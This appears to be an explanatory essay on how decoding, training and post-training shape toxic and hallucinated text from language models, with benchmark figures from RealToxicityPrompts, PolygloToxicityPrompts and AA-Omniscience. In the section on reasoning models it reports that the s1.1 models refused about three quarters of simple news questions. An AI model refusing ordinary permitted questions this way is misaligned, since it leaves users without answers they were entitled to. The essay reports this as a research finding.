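# Toxic and hallucinated text from language models: how far decoding is to blame, and whether controlled decoding suppresses it better than fine-tuning

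## How does a language model choose its words, and what would it mean for that choice to fail?

A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do many systems that translate, summarise documents or answer questions. Their output is usually fluent, but some of it is toxic (roughly, insulting or hateful) and some is made up, which researchers call hallucination. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses the model's probabilities to pick the words, and engineers can change this procedure without changing the model. A bad sentence can therefore come from the probabilities or from the way decoding used them, and better decoding is an obvious fix only in the second case.

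### From scores to words

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary that usually runs to tens of thousands. At each step it processes everything so far, the user's prompt and its own output alike, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities:

p(x) = exp(u(x) / T) / Σ exp(u(y) / T)

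Here u(x) is the logit of token x, the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary, and T is a number called the temperature, which is 1 unless someone changes it. The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. The decoder picks one token and appends it to the text, then the calculation starts again for the next position. This repeats until the decoder picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

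This example uses the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a vocabulary of only five tokens, and invented logits. The columns after the logits show each token's chance of being selected under different settings.

| Next token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 63.6% | 86.5% | 42.9% | 73.1% | 66.5% |
| Sydney | 3 | 23.4% | 11.7% | 26.0% | 26.9% | 24.5% |
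| Melbourne | 2 | 8.6% | 1.6% | 15.8% | 0 | 9.0% |
| Perth | 1 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 0 | 0 |
| purple | 0 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 5.8% | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it always writes "Canberra". Pure sampling picks each token with the probability in the T = 1 column, so it gets the capital wrong 36% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the gaps between the logits, which cuts the error rate to about 13%. Raising it to 2 halves the gaps and increases the error rate to 57%. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

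Two other methods remove the less probable tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, comes from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues' *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) and keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share p. With p at 90%, as in the table, Canberra and Sydney together reach only 87.0%, so Melbourne is kept too, which brings the total to 95.7%. Dividing each probability by 0.957 gives the last column. The advantage over top-k is that nucleus sampling keeps fewer tokens when the model is more confident. If Canberra had a probability of 95%, nucleus sampling would keep only Canberra, while top-k with k = 2 would still keep Sydney.

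Beam search looks further ahead than greedy decoding. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with every possible token, and retains the extensions whose token probabilities have the highest product. With room for two texts, the first step leaves "Canberra" (0.636) and "Sydney" (0.234). Suppose that "Canberra" can continue in many ways, the most likely being a full stop at 0.30, while a full stop follows "Sydney" with probability 0.90. The products are 0.191 for "Canberra." and 0.211 for "Sydney.", so beam search outputs the wrong city where greedy decoding would have output the right one. The search worked as intended, because "Sydney." is the more probable text under this model, but a more probable text can still be false.

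### Why sampling replaced the search for the most probable text

Holtzman and colleagues showed that in open-ended writing, the text a good model finds most probable can be bad. They had GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, 5,000 times per decoding method. Under greedy decoding, 74% of the continuations ended with a phrase looping, meaning that it occurred at least three times in a row. Beam search looped in 29% of cases and human text in 0.28%. Pure sampling hardly ever looped, but it drifted into incoherence. For example, a passage about stranded whales mentioned a "umidauda migration". Both faults were reflected in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, which was 12.4 for human text, 1.5 for greedy output and 22.7 for pure samples. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 scored 13.1 and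 looped 0.36% of the time. Top-k did nearly as well once k was as large as 640, so the exact method may matter less than cutting off the improbable tail at a sensible point.

Their explanation was that people avoid stating the obvious. Human text keeps dipping into less predictable words because those carry the information, and a decoder that maximises probability irons the dips out. They conjectured that larger models with the same word-by-word training objective would be unlikely to solve the problem. That has aged unevenly. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found little looping in several models trained to follow instructions. Looping was common again, at low temperature, in every open reasoning model they tried. (A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers.)

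### Changing the weights or changing the decoding

Developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues any text it receives with text like its training data. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences or rewards for success. Both stages change the weights, the billions of numbers from which the model computes its logits. Fine-tuning means any further training after pretraining.

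*Beyond Tokens*, a survey of the field by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), defines decoding as the procedures that turn a trained model's output probabilities into text, and distinguishes it from training and from the wording of prompts. Decoding does not change the model's weights. It includes temperature and nucleus sampling, as well as controlled decoding, which uses an extra score to steer the choice of tokens or drafts during generation.

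Much of the classic evidence on decoding comes from base models, but post-training changes the probabilities a decoder chooses from. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. In Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, post-training cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and from as many as 12 to about 1.2 at the start of an answer. With so few plausible tokens, temperature and truncation can change little. On science and mathematics exam questions, moving from a cautious setting (T = 0.6, p = 0.9) to pure sampling lowered the 70-billion-parameter base model's accuracy by 14.5 percentage points, from 78.0% to 63.5%, and the assistant version's by 2.6 points.

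Yang and colleagues summarize the loss as typically under a tenth for post-trained models, but in their own figures the 8-billion-parameter assistant fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, losing a fifth of its score. Small assistants, at least of that generation, still depend on their decoding settings.

In another experiment, they let a 70-billion-parameter base model write and inserted a single word from a much smaller assistant whenever the base model's confidence dropped. The number of plausible next tokens fell, much as it does after post-training. They infer that post-training may largely steer a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contains. If so, a decoder could in principle reach some of the same paths without changing the weights.

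### What counts as toxic and what counts as hallucinated

Most research on toxicity borrows its definition from the moderation of online comments. Perspective API scores comments for publishers and moderators, and its page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition depends on how readers react, not on the model's intent or whether the comment is true. In practice, a classifier is used in place of readers, and it has faults of its own.

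Hallucinated text is false or unsupported. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and uses a common division into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, although the word appears in the prompt and has only one D. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each confidently gave the wrong title and the wrong year.

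The same division separates a summary that misreports its source document from an answer that misstates history. It matters for decoding because the correct figure for a summary is in the prompt, where a decoder can check candidate words against it. An answer giving the title of someone's dissertation depends instead on whether the model stored that title during training. If it did not, the fact is absent from the probabilities, and no rule for picking tokens can supply it. A summary may also add something true that its source never mentions. This counts as a hallucination if the test is whether the source supports the claim, but not if the test is whether the claim is true, so the two kinds of test can give different hallucination rates for the same model.

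### Three meanings of "a failure of decoding"

People who blame decoding for bad text may have any of three faults in mind: the unlucky draw, the bad distribution or the snowball. A cure for one can be useless or harmful for another.

In an unlucky draw, the probabilities are sound but the random choice lands on an improbable bad token, such as "purple" in the table. A 1% risk at each step gives an 87% chance of at least one such token in 200 tokens. These tokens come from what Holtzman and colleagues call the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of very improbable tokens to which the model assigns too much total probability. The remedy is to truncate the distribution or lower the temperature. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why truncation works. It proves that discarding tokens below a probability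 threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it is a possible continuation in the language the model imitates. This guarantee does not rule out false or toxic text, because people do write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and they also write insults.

In a bad distribution the probabilities themselves favour the bad text, and the decoder only reveals this. If the logits of Canberra and Sydney in the table are swapped, greedy decoding writes "Sydney" every time. Lowering the temperature, the usual cure for an unlucky draw, makes this fault worse. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of the right answer falls from 23.4% to 11.7%. Changing the probabilities helps, whether by fine-tuning, by putting the missing information into the prompt, or by controlled decoding with a score that lowers the bad token's probability.

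The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) makes the same distinction between search errors, where the decoder misses the translation with the highest score, and model errors, where the model assigns a higher probability to a worse translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a way to eliminate search errors. Each added token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so the probability can only fall as the text grows. They could therefore abandon any partial translation once its probability dropped below that of the best complete one, and still be certain of finding the most probable translation. For 51.8% of the 2,169 English sentences they translated into German, the most probable translation was an empty string. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while ordinary beam search scored 30.3.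 Beam search had missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and these search errors had kept the system usable by hiding the model errors.

Reasoning models may loop for a similar reason. Pipis and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to open models from 2025, using greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. A perfect copy would loop no more than the original, so the smaller model must have learned the wrong probabilities. Pipis and colleagues use a path-finding puzzle to show how this can happen. Suppose the training examples take the correct one of five paths 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot learn which path is correct spreads the 70% evenly, giving each path 14%. Going back still has a probability of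 30%, so greedy decoding selects it repeatedly. Raising the temperature to 1 broke most of the loops, but small models trained on one version of the puzzle still needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a "stopgap" when learning errors are this large.

A base model that has learned from abusive forums may predict abuse very accurately. Its distribution then describes the training text very well, and is bad only because readers don't want toxic output. Imitating the same text more closely will not fix this.

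An early bad token can snowball, making later ones more probable, because the model computes each new set of logits from text that now contains the mistake. Suppose a model samples "Sydney" when naming Australia's capital. A sentence about the parliament in Sydney is then a natural continuation, even if the model would place the parliament correctly when asked directly. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) documented this pattern in ChatGPT and GPT-4, using 1,500 yes-or-no questions too hard to answer in a single step. Both models nearly always opened with "Yes" or "No" and then justified it. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and wrongly gave its factors as 13 and 745. In a fresh session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of the false claims it had made in support of wrong answers, and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

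Error rates were about as high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 as under greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues argue that top-k and nucleus sampling could only make an early commitment more likely, since they narrow the choice of first token. To prevent snowballing, a model needs to avoid the early mistake or recover from it. Beam search might help because it keeps several possible openings under consideration, but OpenAI's interface did not allow the researchers to test it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer greatly improved accuracy, though most of the remaining wrong answers still contained snowballed claims. Zhang and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning on examples that present a wrong solution and then correct it.

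Some newer models still have this problem. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were almost perfect when the record was clean. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be because reinforcement learning rewards success at the task over continuing the pattern, or because these models do their working afresh at each turn. Deleting the earlier turns, which changes neither the weights nor the decoder, also helped the models that do not reason first.

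## How often do models write toxic text, and where does it come from?

In 2020, leading base models given 25 tries per prompt wrote something toxic at least once for about half of a large set of harmless prompts. That figure is still widely quoted and is easy to misread, because a single continuation was toxic far less often. Many of the "harmless" prompts were also the openings of sentences that ended in toxic text.

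### The RealToxicityPrompts benchmark

The figure comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), who took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with the Perspective API. They picked 25,000 from each quarter of the 0-to-1 toxicity scale, cut each sentence in half, and used the first halves, about 12 tokens long, as prompts. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more on their own and count as toxic, and the other 77,000 count as harmless. Five base models then continued each prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens, under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9.

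The table shows the toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. It also shows the lowest average share of continuations that are toxic that could produce that probability, as calculated below.

| Model | Harmless prompts | Lowest rate per continuation | Toxic prompts | Lowest rate per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.60 | 3.6% | 0.90 | 8.8% |
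| GPT-2 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.88 | 8.1% |
| GPT-3 | 0.50 | 2.7% | 0.87 | 7.8% |
| CTRL | 0.50 | 2.7% | 0.85 | 7.3% |
| CTRL-Wiki | 0.44 | 2.3% | 0.82 | 6.6% |

GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters as the small GPT-2, but their results in this test were almost the same. CTRL is a 2019 model that takes a control token naming the kind of text to write, such as web text or Wikipedia text (CTRL-Wiki).

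The models also wrote toxic text without a prompt. Gehman and colleagues gave each model only the start-of-text marker and recorded the highest toxicity score in each batch of samples. They call the average of these highest scores expected maximum toxicity, and for GPT-2 it was 0.65 in batches of 100. All five models passed 0.5 within 100 samples, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000.

More than a third of the "harmless" prompts came from human-written sentences that the classifier rated toxic as a whole, since half of the source sentences were toxic but only 22,000 of the prompts were. The harmless prompts that led every model to produce toxic text tended to contain an opening quotation mark or to break off in a phrase such as "full of". An ordinary autocomplete system would presumably receive a milder mix of prompts. With no prompt, GPT-2's toxicity probability over 25 samples was 0.33, compared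 with 0.48 for the harmless prompts.

### From 25 tries to one

Users usually see one continuation, not the worst of 25. If every continuation has the same chance q of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 is 1 − (1 − q)^25. Setting this equal to 0.48 and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.52^(1/25) = 0.026

So GPT-2 wrote toxic text in at least 2.6% of its continuations of harmless prompts, or about one in 39.

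This is a minimum because some prompts are riskier than others. When a prompt is already likely to produce a toxic text in 25 tries, extra risk raises the average rate but adds little to the toxicity probability. If half the prompts carried no risk, the other half would need a toxicity probability of 0.96 to bring the overall probability to 0.48. That requires a 12% risk per continuation, so the average over all prompts would be 6%, more than twice the minimum.

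Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar (2026) later measured the single-sample rate directly in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*. They had the small GPT-2 write one continuation per prompt, with the same length limit and nucleus setting, and found that 4.2% scored 0.5 or more. They describe the prompts as non-toxic, but also say they took them by index range from the whole dataset, which would include toxic ones. The result is consistent with the 2020 figures in either case, since those figures imply a minimum of 3.8% for the full mixture of prompts.

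Even rates this low matter for a widely used system. A service that completes a million sentences a day would write 26,000 toxic ones at a rate of 2.6%, and ten at a rate of one in 100,000. Someone who reads 1,000 completions from a model with a toxicity rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of seeing at least one toxic text. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a report on a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters, suggests that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be very problematic for an application.

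### How far to trust the classifier

All of these rates depend on the Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores the toxicity of short texts without information about who wrote them, to whom, or in reply to what. Jigsaw trained it on human comments, so text from a language model differs from its training data. To check its scores, Gehman and colleagues judged 100 human web documents and 100 texts from GPT-2 themselves. Their judgments correlated with the scores at 0.83 for the web documents but only 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts.

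Some of Perspective API's errors follow a pattern. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Jigsaw's own early tests found that it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic because of the identity term. Later studies found that it too often flags African American English, reclaimed slurs and posts by LGBTQ people, and that it misses hatred expressed without slurs. This is probably because it relies on surface features such as swearwords, identity terms and marks of dialect. Outsiders cannot establish the cause, because Jigsaw has not documented who labelled the training comments or exactly which comments they saw.

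These biases distort absolute rates more than they distort comparisons between models. Gehman and colleagues found that the racial bias in the scores did not depend on which model had written the text. A comparison can still be misleading if the models' writing differs, for example in sentence length. *GLM-130B* (2022), a report on a Chinese-English model, notes that scores seem to rise with sentence length, so the model's developers scored only the first complete sentence of each continuation.

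Researchers also disagree about what a score means. Gehman and colleagues treat 0.7 as a 70% probability that the text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrated the scores. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, which resembles no real collection of text. The objection matters most when toxicity is rare. In an evenly split collection, a score of 0.9 can mean a 90% probability that the text is toxic. If only 3% of texts are toxic, harmless texts outnumber toxic ones by 32 to 1, and the same score means a probability of about 22%. This calculation assumes that the classifier responds to each kind of text in the same way in both collections. Real error rates may be better or worse, but a reported toxicity rate of 2% or 3% could include many false alarms.

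Jigsaw has also retrained the classifier without version numbers or a public list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts and found that about 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic, while 232 had moved the other way. This cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models in HELM, a widely used collection of language model tests. Toxicity rates from 2020 and 2026 are therefore not directly comparable.

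As of early December 2026 the service is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare a new classifier with the old one on those texts, but not on new model output. Open classifiers exist, but the most widely used one, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's data and shares some of the same faults.

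### Toxicity in the training text

To trace the source of the toxicity, Gehman and colleagues scored documents from GPT-2's original training corpus and from an open replica, which supplied the benchmark's prompts. They found that 4.3% of documents in the original scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, compared with 2.1% in the replica. The original had about twice the share of toxic documents even though OpenAI had tried to exclude offensive material with a blocklist of Reddit communities. Both figures are close to estimates of 0.1% to 3% for the internet in general.

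At least 3% of the replica's documents had been shared in Reddit communities that Reddit later banned or restricted. News sites with poor records for accuracy supplied more toxic documents than reliable sites did. GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 documents that users had shared in one restricted political forum.

When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on toxic documents, its unprompted toxicity probability rose from 0.33 to 0.93. This is stronger evidence that training text is a cause of toxic output than the correlation between the two, which is only suggestive. GPT-1, the most toxic of the five models, was trained on a collection of books that was also high in toxicity.

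Without a prompt, GPT-2 had a 0.33 probability of producing toxic text at least once in 25 samples, which corresponds to 1.6% per sample. Unlike the 2.6% figure, this is not a minimum, because every unprompted sample starts from the same point and so carries the same risk. It is well below the 4.3% of training documents that were toxic. The comparison is rough, since 20 tokens leave less room for an insult than a whole web page does, but it gives no evidence that GPT-2 was more toxic than its sources.

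Larger models seem to learn the toxic part of the web better. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) compared the Pythia models, a family of base models trained on the same data that differ only in size. Average toxicity rose from the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, and levelled off at about 2.8 billion. The researchers suggest that toxic language is a rare pattern that only a large enough model can learn. Across unrelated families, they found almost no correlation between size and toxicity (0.015), which fits the near-identical results of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

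Several developers have used the Perspective API to filter training text. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this removes a disproportionate share of African American English and of writing by LGBTQ people, and that developers then use the same classifier to evaluate the finished model. That evaluation can hardly reveal the filter's mistakes.

### Models follow the prompt

The prompt also strongly influences how toxic a model's text is. In the benchmark's human sentences, the toxicity of the first half is very slightly anti-correlated with that of the second (r = −0.08). Du and colleagues had GLaM continue 10,000 of the prompts, 25 times each, and found that its continuations were more toxic after more toxic prompts, while the original human endings were slightly less toxic. They attribute this to a common fault of large models, which are sometimes too strongly influenced by a prompt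 and may repeat phrases from it. *GLM-130B* reports the same rise in toxicity for its own model and for GPT-3.

But the contrast with people is weaker than it looks, because Gehman and colleagues selected sentences by their overall score. A highly toxic sentence with a mild opening almost has to have a toxic ending, which pushes the human figures towards an anti-correlation. Du and colleagues themselves use this selection to explain why the human endings of mild prompts are so toxic. In text not selected this way, insults probably cluster, because an abusive post tends to stay abusive. A model that continues a toxic opening with more toxic text may therefore be predicting web text quite accurately.

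CTRL-Wiki shows how much toxicity depends on the prompt. Unprompted, it was clearly milder than the other four models, but with harmless prompts its toxicity probability was 0.44, close to GPT-2's 0.48. Gehman and colleagues found this surprising in a model "trained on just Wikipedia", but their description of the set-up suggests a simple explanation. CTRL-Wiki is the ordinary CTRL model with a control token for Wikipedia text, so it also learned from the rest of CTRL's training data. It writes like an encyclopedia when the token is its only context, but half a sentence from a page popular on Reddit is a stronger cue to the kind of text that should follow, so the model continues in that style.

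### What temperature and truncation change

If toxic tokens came mainly from the unreliable tail of improbable words, a stricter decoder would remove them. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on GPT-2 Large and CTRL by varying temperature, top-k, nucleus size and beam size, and scoring 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens for toxicity at each setting.

Results with short-story prompts partly supported the idea. Lowering the temperature reduced toxicity. Raising p in nucleus sampling made little difference until p reached 0.9 for GPT-2 Large and 0.8 for CTRL, after which toxicity increased. Xu and colleagues conclude that toxic tokens are more likely to lie in the tail of the distribution, the last 10% or 20% of the probability mass.

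Yet even severe truncation left a good deal of toxicity. With top-k sampling, GPT-2 Large's stories had an average toxicity score of 0.216 at k = 10 and 0.209 at k = 40, so stronger truncation within this range did not reduce toxicity. GPT-2's training corpus averaged only 0.133.

Xu and colleagues took that last gap as evidence that the model amplifies toxicity. They found that GPT-2 spreads its probability a little more evenly across words than the word frequencies in its training text, which makes rare toxic words more likely. This explanation is doubtful, because excess probability on rare words cannot account for the toxicity that remains when sampling is limited to ten candidates. The comparison is also between fiction (one prompt concerns a god who hunts other gods) and general web pages, and violent stories may well score higher whether a person or a model writes them.

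The pattern reversed when Xu and colleagues used the 5,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, with settings that favour probable tokens producing more toxicity. The average toxicity score was 0.492 at k = 10 and 0.470 at k = 40. Beam search, which favours probable text more than any of the sampling methods, increased toxicity further, especially with a large beam. After an abusive opening, abusive words are among the most probable, so a decoder that favours probable words selects them more often.

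In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) measured hostility towards social groups instead of toxicity. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, an open base model with 1.3 billion parameters, prompts that named different groups, such as "The man worked as". One classifier detected negative sentiment and another detected negative regard, meaning text that portrays the group unfavourably. Decoding settings that allowed more varied text also produced more negative text. As k changed, the share of GPT-2's texts with negative regard for Asian people ranged from 16.5% to 36.8%, and no setting brought it near zero. One example, generated at a very cautious p of 0.2, continues "the woman worked as a" with "prostitute".

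The choice of decoder can thus considerably raise or lower a base model's toxicity. But of the three faults that might be called decoding failures, a bad distribution best explains most of this evidence. Unlucky draws account for some of the toxic text that follows harmless prompts, and top-p sampling with p at 0.8 or 0.9 avoids them and takes little compute. But unlucky draws cannot explain the toxicity that remains under top-k sampling at k = 10, or why more conservative decoding makes the output more toxic when the prompt is toxic.

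Snowballing probably contributes too, since a toxic word the model has just written should make more toxic text likely, much as a toxic prompt does. None of these experiments isolates that effect, and it can build up only a little in 20-token continuations.

All three sets of experiments on decoding settings used base models. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that temperature would matter less for assistants, but those results did not concern toxicity.

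### Rates after post-training

Post-training greatly reduces toxicity on harmless prompts. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compares the base and assistant versions of models from 2023 and 2024 on toxic and harmless prompts from DecodingTrust, a 2023 test suite that reuses part of RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the models' toxicity probabilities.

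| Model | Harmless prompts, base | Harmless prompts, assistant | Toxic prompts, base | Toxic prompts, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 2.6% | 98.8% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 4.7% | 99.5% | 79.3% |

The paper defines this measure as an average score, which cannot be right. Llama's base model has a figure of 98.8% on toxic prompts but an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84, and an average cannot exceed the average of the maxima. The percentages are presumably shares of prompts, as in the 2020 benchmark. The results do not reliably show that Llama's base model is less toxic than GPT-2 was, because the classifier and the set of prompts have changed. The comparison between base model and assistant is more reliable because both were tested in the same way. Llama's figure was almost nine tenths lower for the assistant than for the base model on harmless prompts, and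 little more than a third lower on toxic ones.

*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested the same assistant with prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful without containing a slur. It reports a "toxic ratio" of 39.5% for the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, and between 33.7% and 38.3% for three other small assistants from the Llama and Qwen families. The paper calls this a stress test, and the results are weak evidence about everyday use. Published toxicity rates for this one Llama model run from 2.6% to 62.8%, so a rate is almost meaningless without a description of the prompts.

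Later training can also undo the improvement. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared open assistants of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with reasoning models made from similar ones. They asked each to continue 1,200 toxic prompts and scored only the final answers, leaving out the working. The ordinary assistants had an average toxicity score of 0.18. The outcome for reasoning models depended on how developers had trained them:

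- Models that had learned to imitate worked examples of reasoning averaged 0.42. An explicit instruction to avoid toxic content lowered this only to 0.41.
- Models trained by reinforcement learning averaged 0.31, or 0.21 with the instruction.
- Models that had learned from the output of a stronger reasoning model averaged 0.20, or 0.14 with the instruction, about the same as the ordinary assistants.

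The first result comes from three sizes of one model family, s1.1, which also had broader problems. These models refused about three quarters of simple questions about the news and almost never answered one correctly. The 0.42 figure may therefore reflect one training recipe more than reasoning models in general.

Kini and colleagues propose that toxicity rises because training moves a model away from its original distribution, a shift they measured by KL divergence. The data support this only loosely. On toxic prompts with a neutral instruction, the small model that learned from a stronger one drifted slightly further than the one trained by reinforcement learning (357 against 346), yet models that learned this way were much less toxic than the reinforcement-learning models. The direction of the change seems to matter at least as much as its size.

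### Languages other than English

PolygloToxicityPrompts extended the benchmark to 17 languages. Jain and colleagues collected 425,000 prompts, mostly from web documents in the original languages, and tested 62 models on a sample of 5,000 per language. The prompts average about 400 tokens, much longer than those of 2020. Each model wrote ten continuations of up to 512 tokens at a temperature of 0.7.

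Post-training again had a large effect. Average toxicity ranged from 0.078 for the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to 0.328 for a Pythia base model. Instruction tuning and preference tuning both reduced toxicity, and the choice of preference-tuning method made no significant difference.

Jain and colleagues compared three multilingual model families and found that toxicity was highest in Hindi and Czech and lowest in Russian and Dutch. Toxicity was also higher in languages with less available text. This effect was small for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the only commercial assistant among the three. Its average toxicity was 0.197 in languages with the most text and 0.216 in those with the least, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of ten rose only from 26.4% to 27.1%. For the largest version of BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model, that share rose more, from 34.2%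 to 41.6%.

The classifier makes comparisons between languages less reliable. Hartmann and colleagues cite one study in which it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and another in which it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. If the classifier still misses much Hindi abuse, the high rate reported for Hindi is an underestimate. The gap between any two languages could come from the models, the classifier or the prompts. Jain and colleagues had to translate some of the prompts because they found too little toxic text in nine of the languages.

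### Current frontier models

There appears to be no published result of this kind for the leading commercial models of late 2026. Kini and colleagues, who examined developers' reports on earlier models, say that those on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cover safety and stereotyping but not toxicity.

Safety results are a poor substitute for toxicity measurements because they mostly concern whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Jain and colleagues compared Perspective scores with labels from Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, and concluded that toxicity and unsafety are related but distinct. For example, a model can politely explain how to make a weapon, or insult someone without helping anyone do harm.

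A current frontier assistant probably rarely writes toxic text in response to an ordinary request. Even small assistants from 2023 and 2024 did so for only a few per cent of harmless prompts. It is much harder to guess how a current assistant responds when it has to continue, translate or role-play abusive text. Developers have a few weeks left to run the 2020 test with its original classifier.

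## How often do models hallucinate?

Hallucination rates, unlike toxicity rates, are available for the leading models of late 2026. They vary widely, even within one family of models. OpenAI's GPT-5 models had an error rate of about 1% on one test, while the standard GPT-5 averaged 72% on another. Much of the spread depends on how hard the questions are and on whether researchers divide the errors by all the questions, only the questions a model answered, only those it did not answer correctly, or the separate claims in a long reply.

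### Hard questions answered from memory

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests what a model knows without web search or other tools. It started with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and abstaining (answering "I don't know") scores zero. The net score runs from −100 to 100. In the paper of the same name, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) justify the penalty on the grounds that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining, which reinforces overconfidence during post-training.

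The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + unanswered)

The divisor counts only the questions the model did not answer correctly, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one. Multiplying the rate by the percentage of questions not answered correctly gives the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. A model with 68% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate gives 32 × 0.70, or about 22, wrong answers per 100.

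As of early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with both the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate sounds alarming, at roughly 57%, because it is the share of wrong answers among only the 21 questions per 100 that the model did not get right.

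Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest listed rate, about 4%, which means they gave at most 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. Only Fable 5.2 has a net score above 64, so neither Gemini model can have got more than about 66% right. Each must also have abstained or answered only in part on roughly a third or more of the questions.

The table compares Fable 5.2 with three invented models. The first three columns of figures are per 100 questions.

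| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Frequent guesser (invented) | 68 | 22.4 | 9.6 | 70% | 25% |
| Cautious model (invented) | 30 | 7 | 63 | 10% | 19% |
| Silent model (invented) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | none given |

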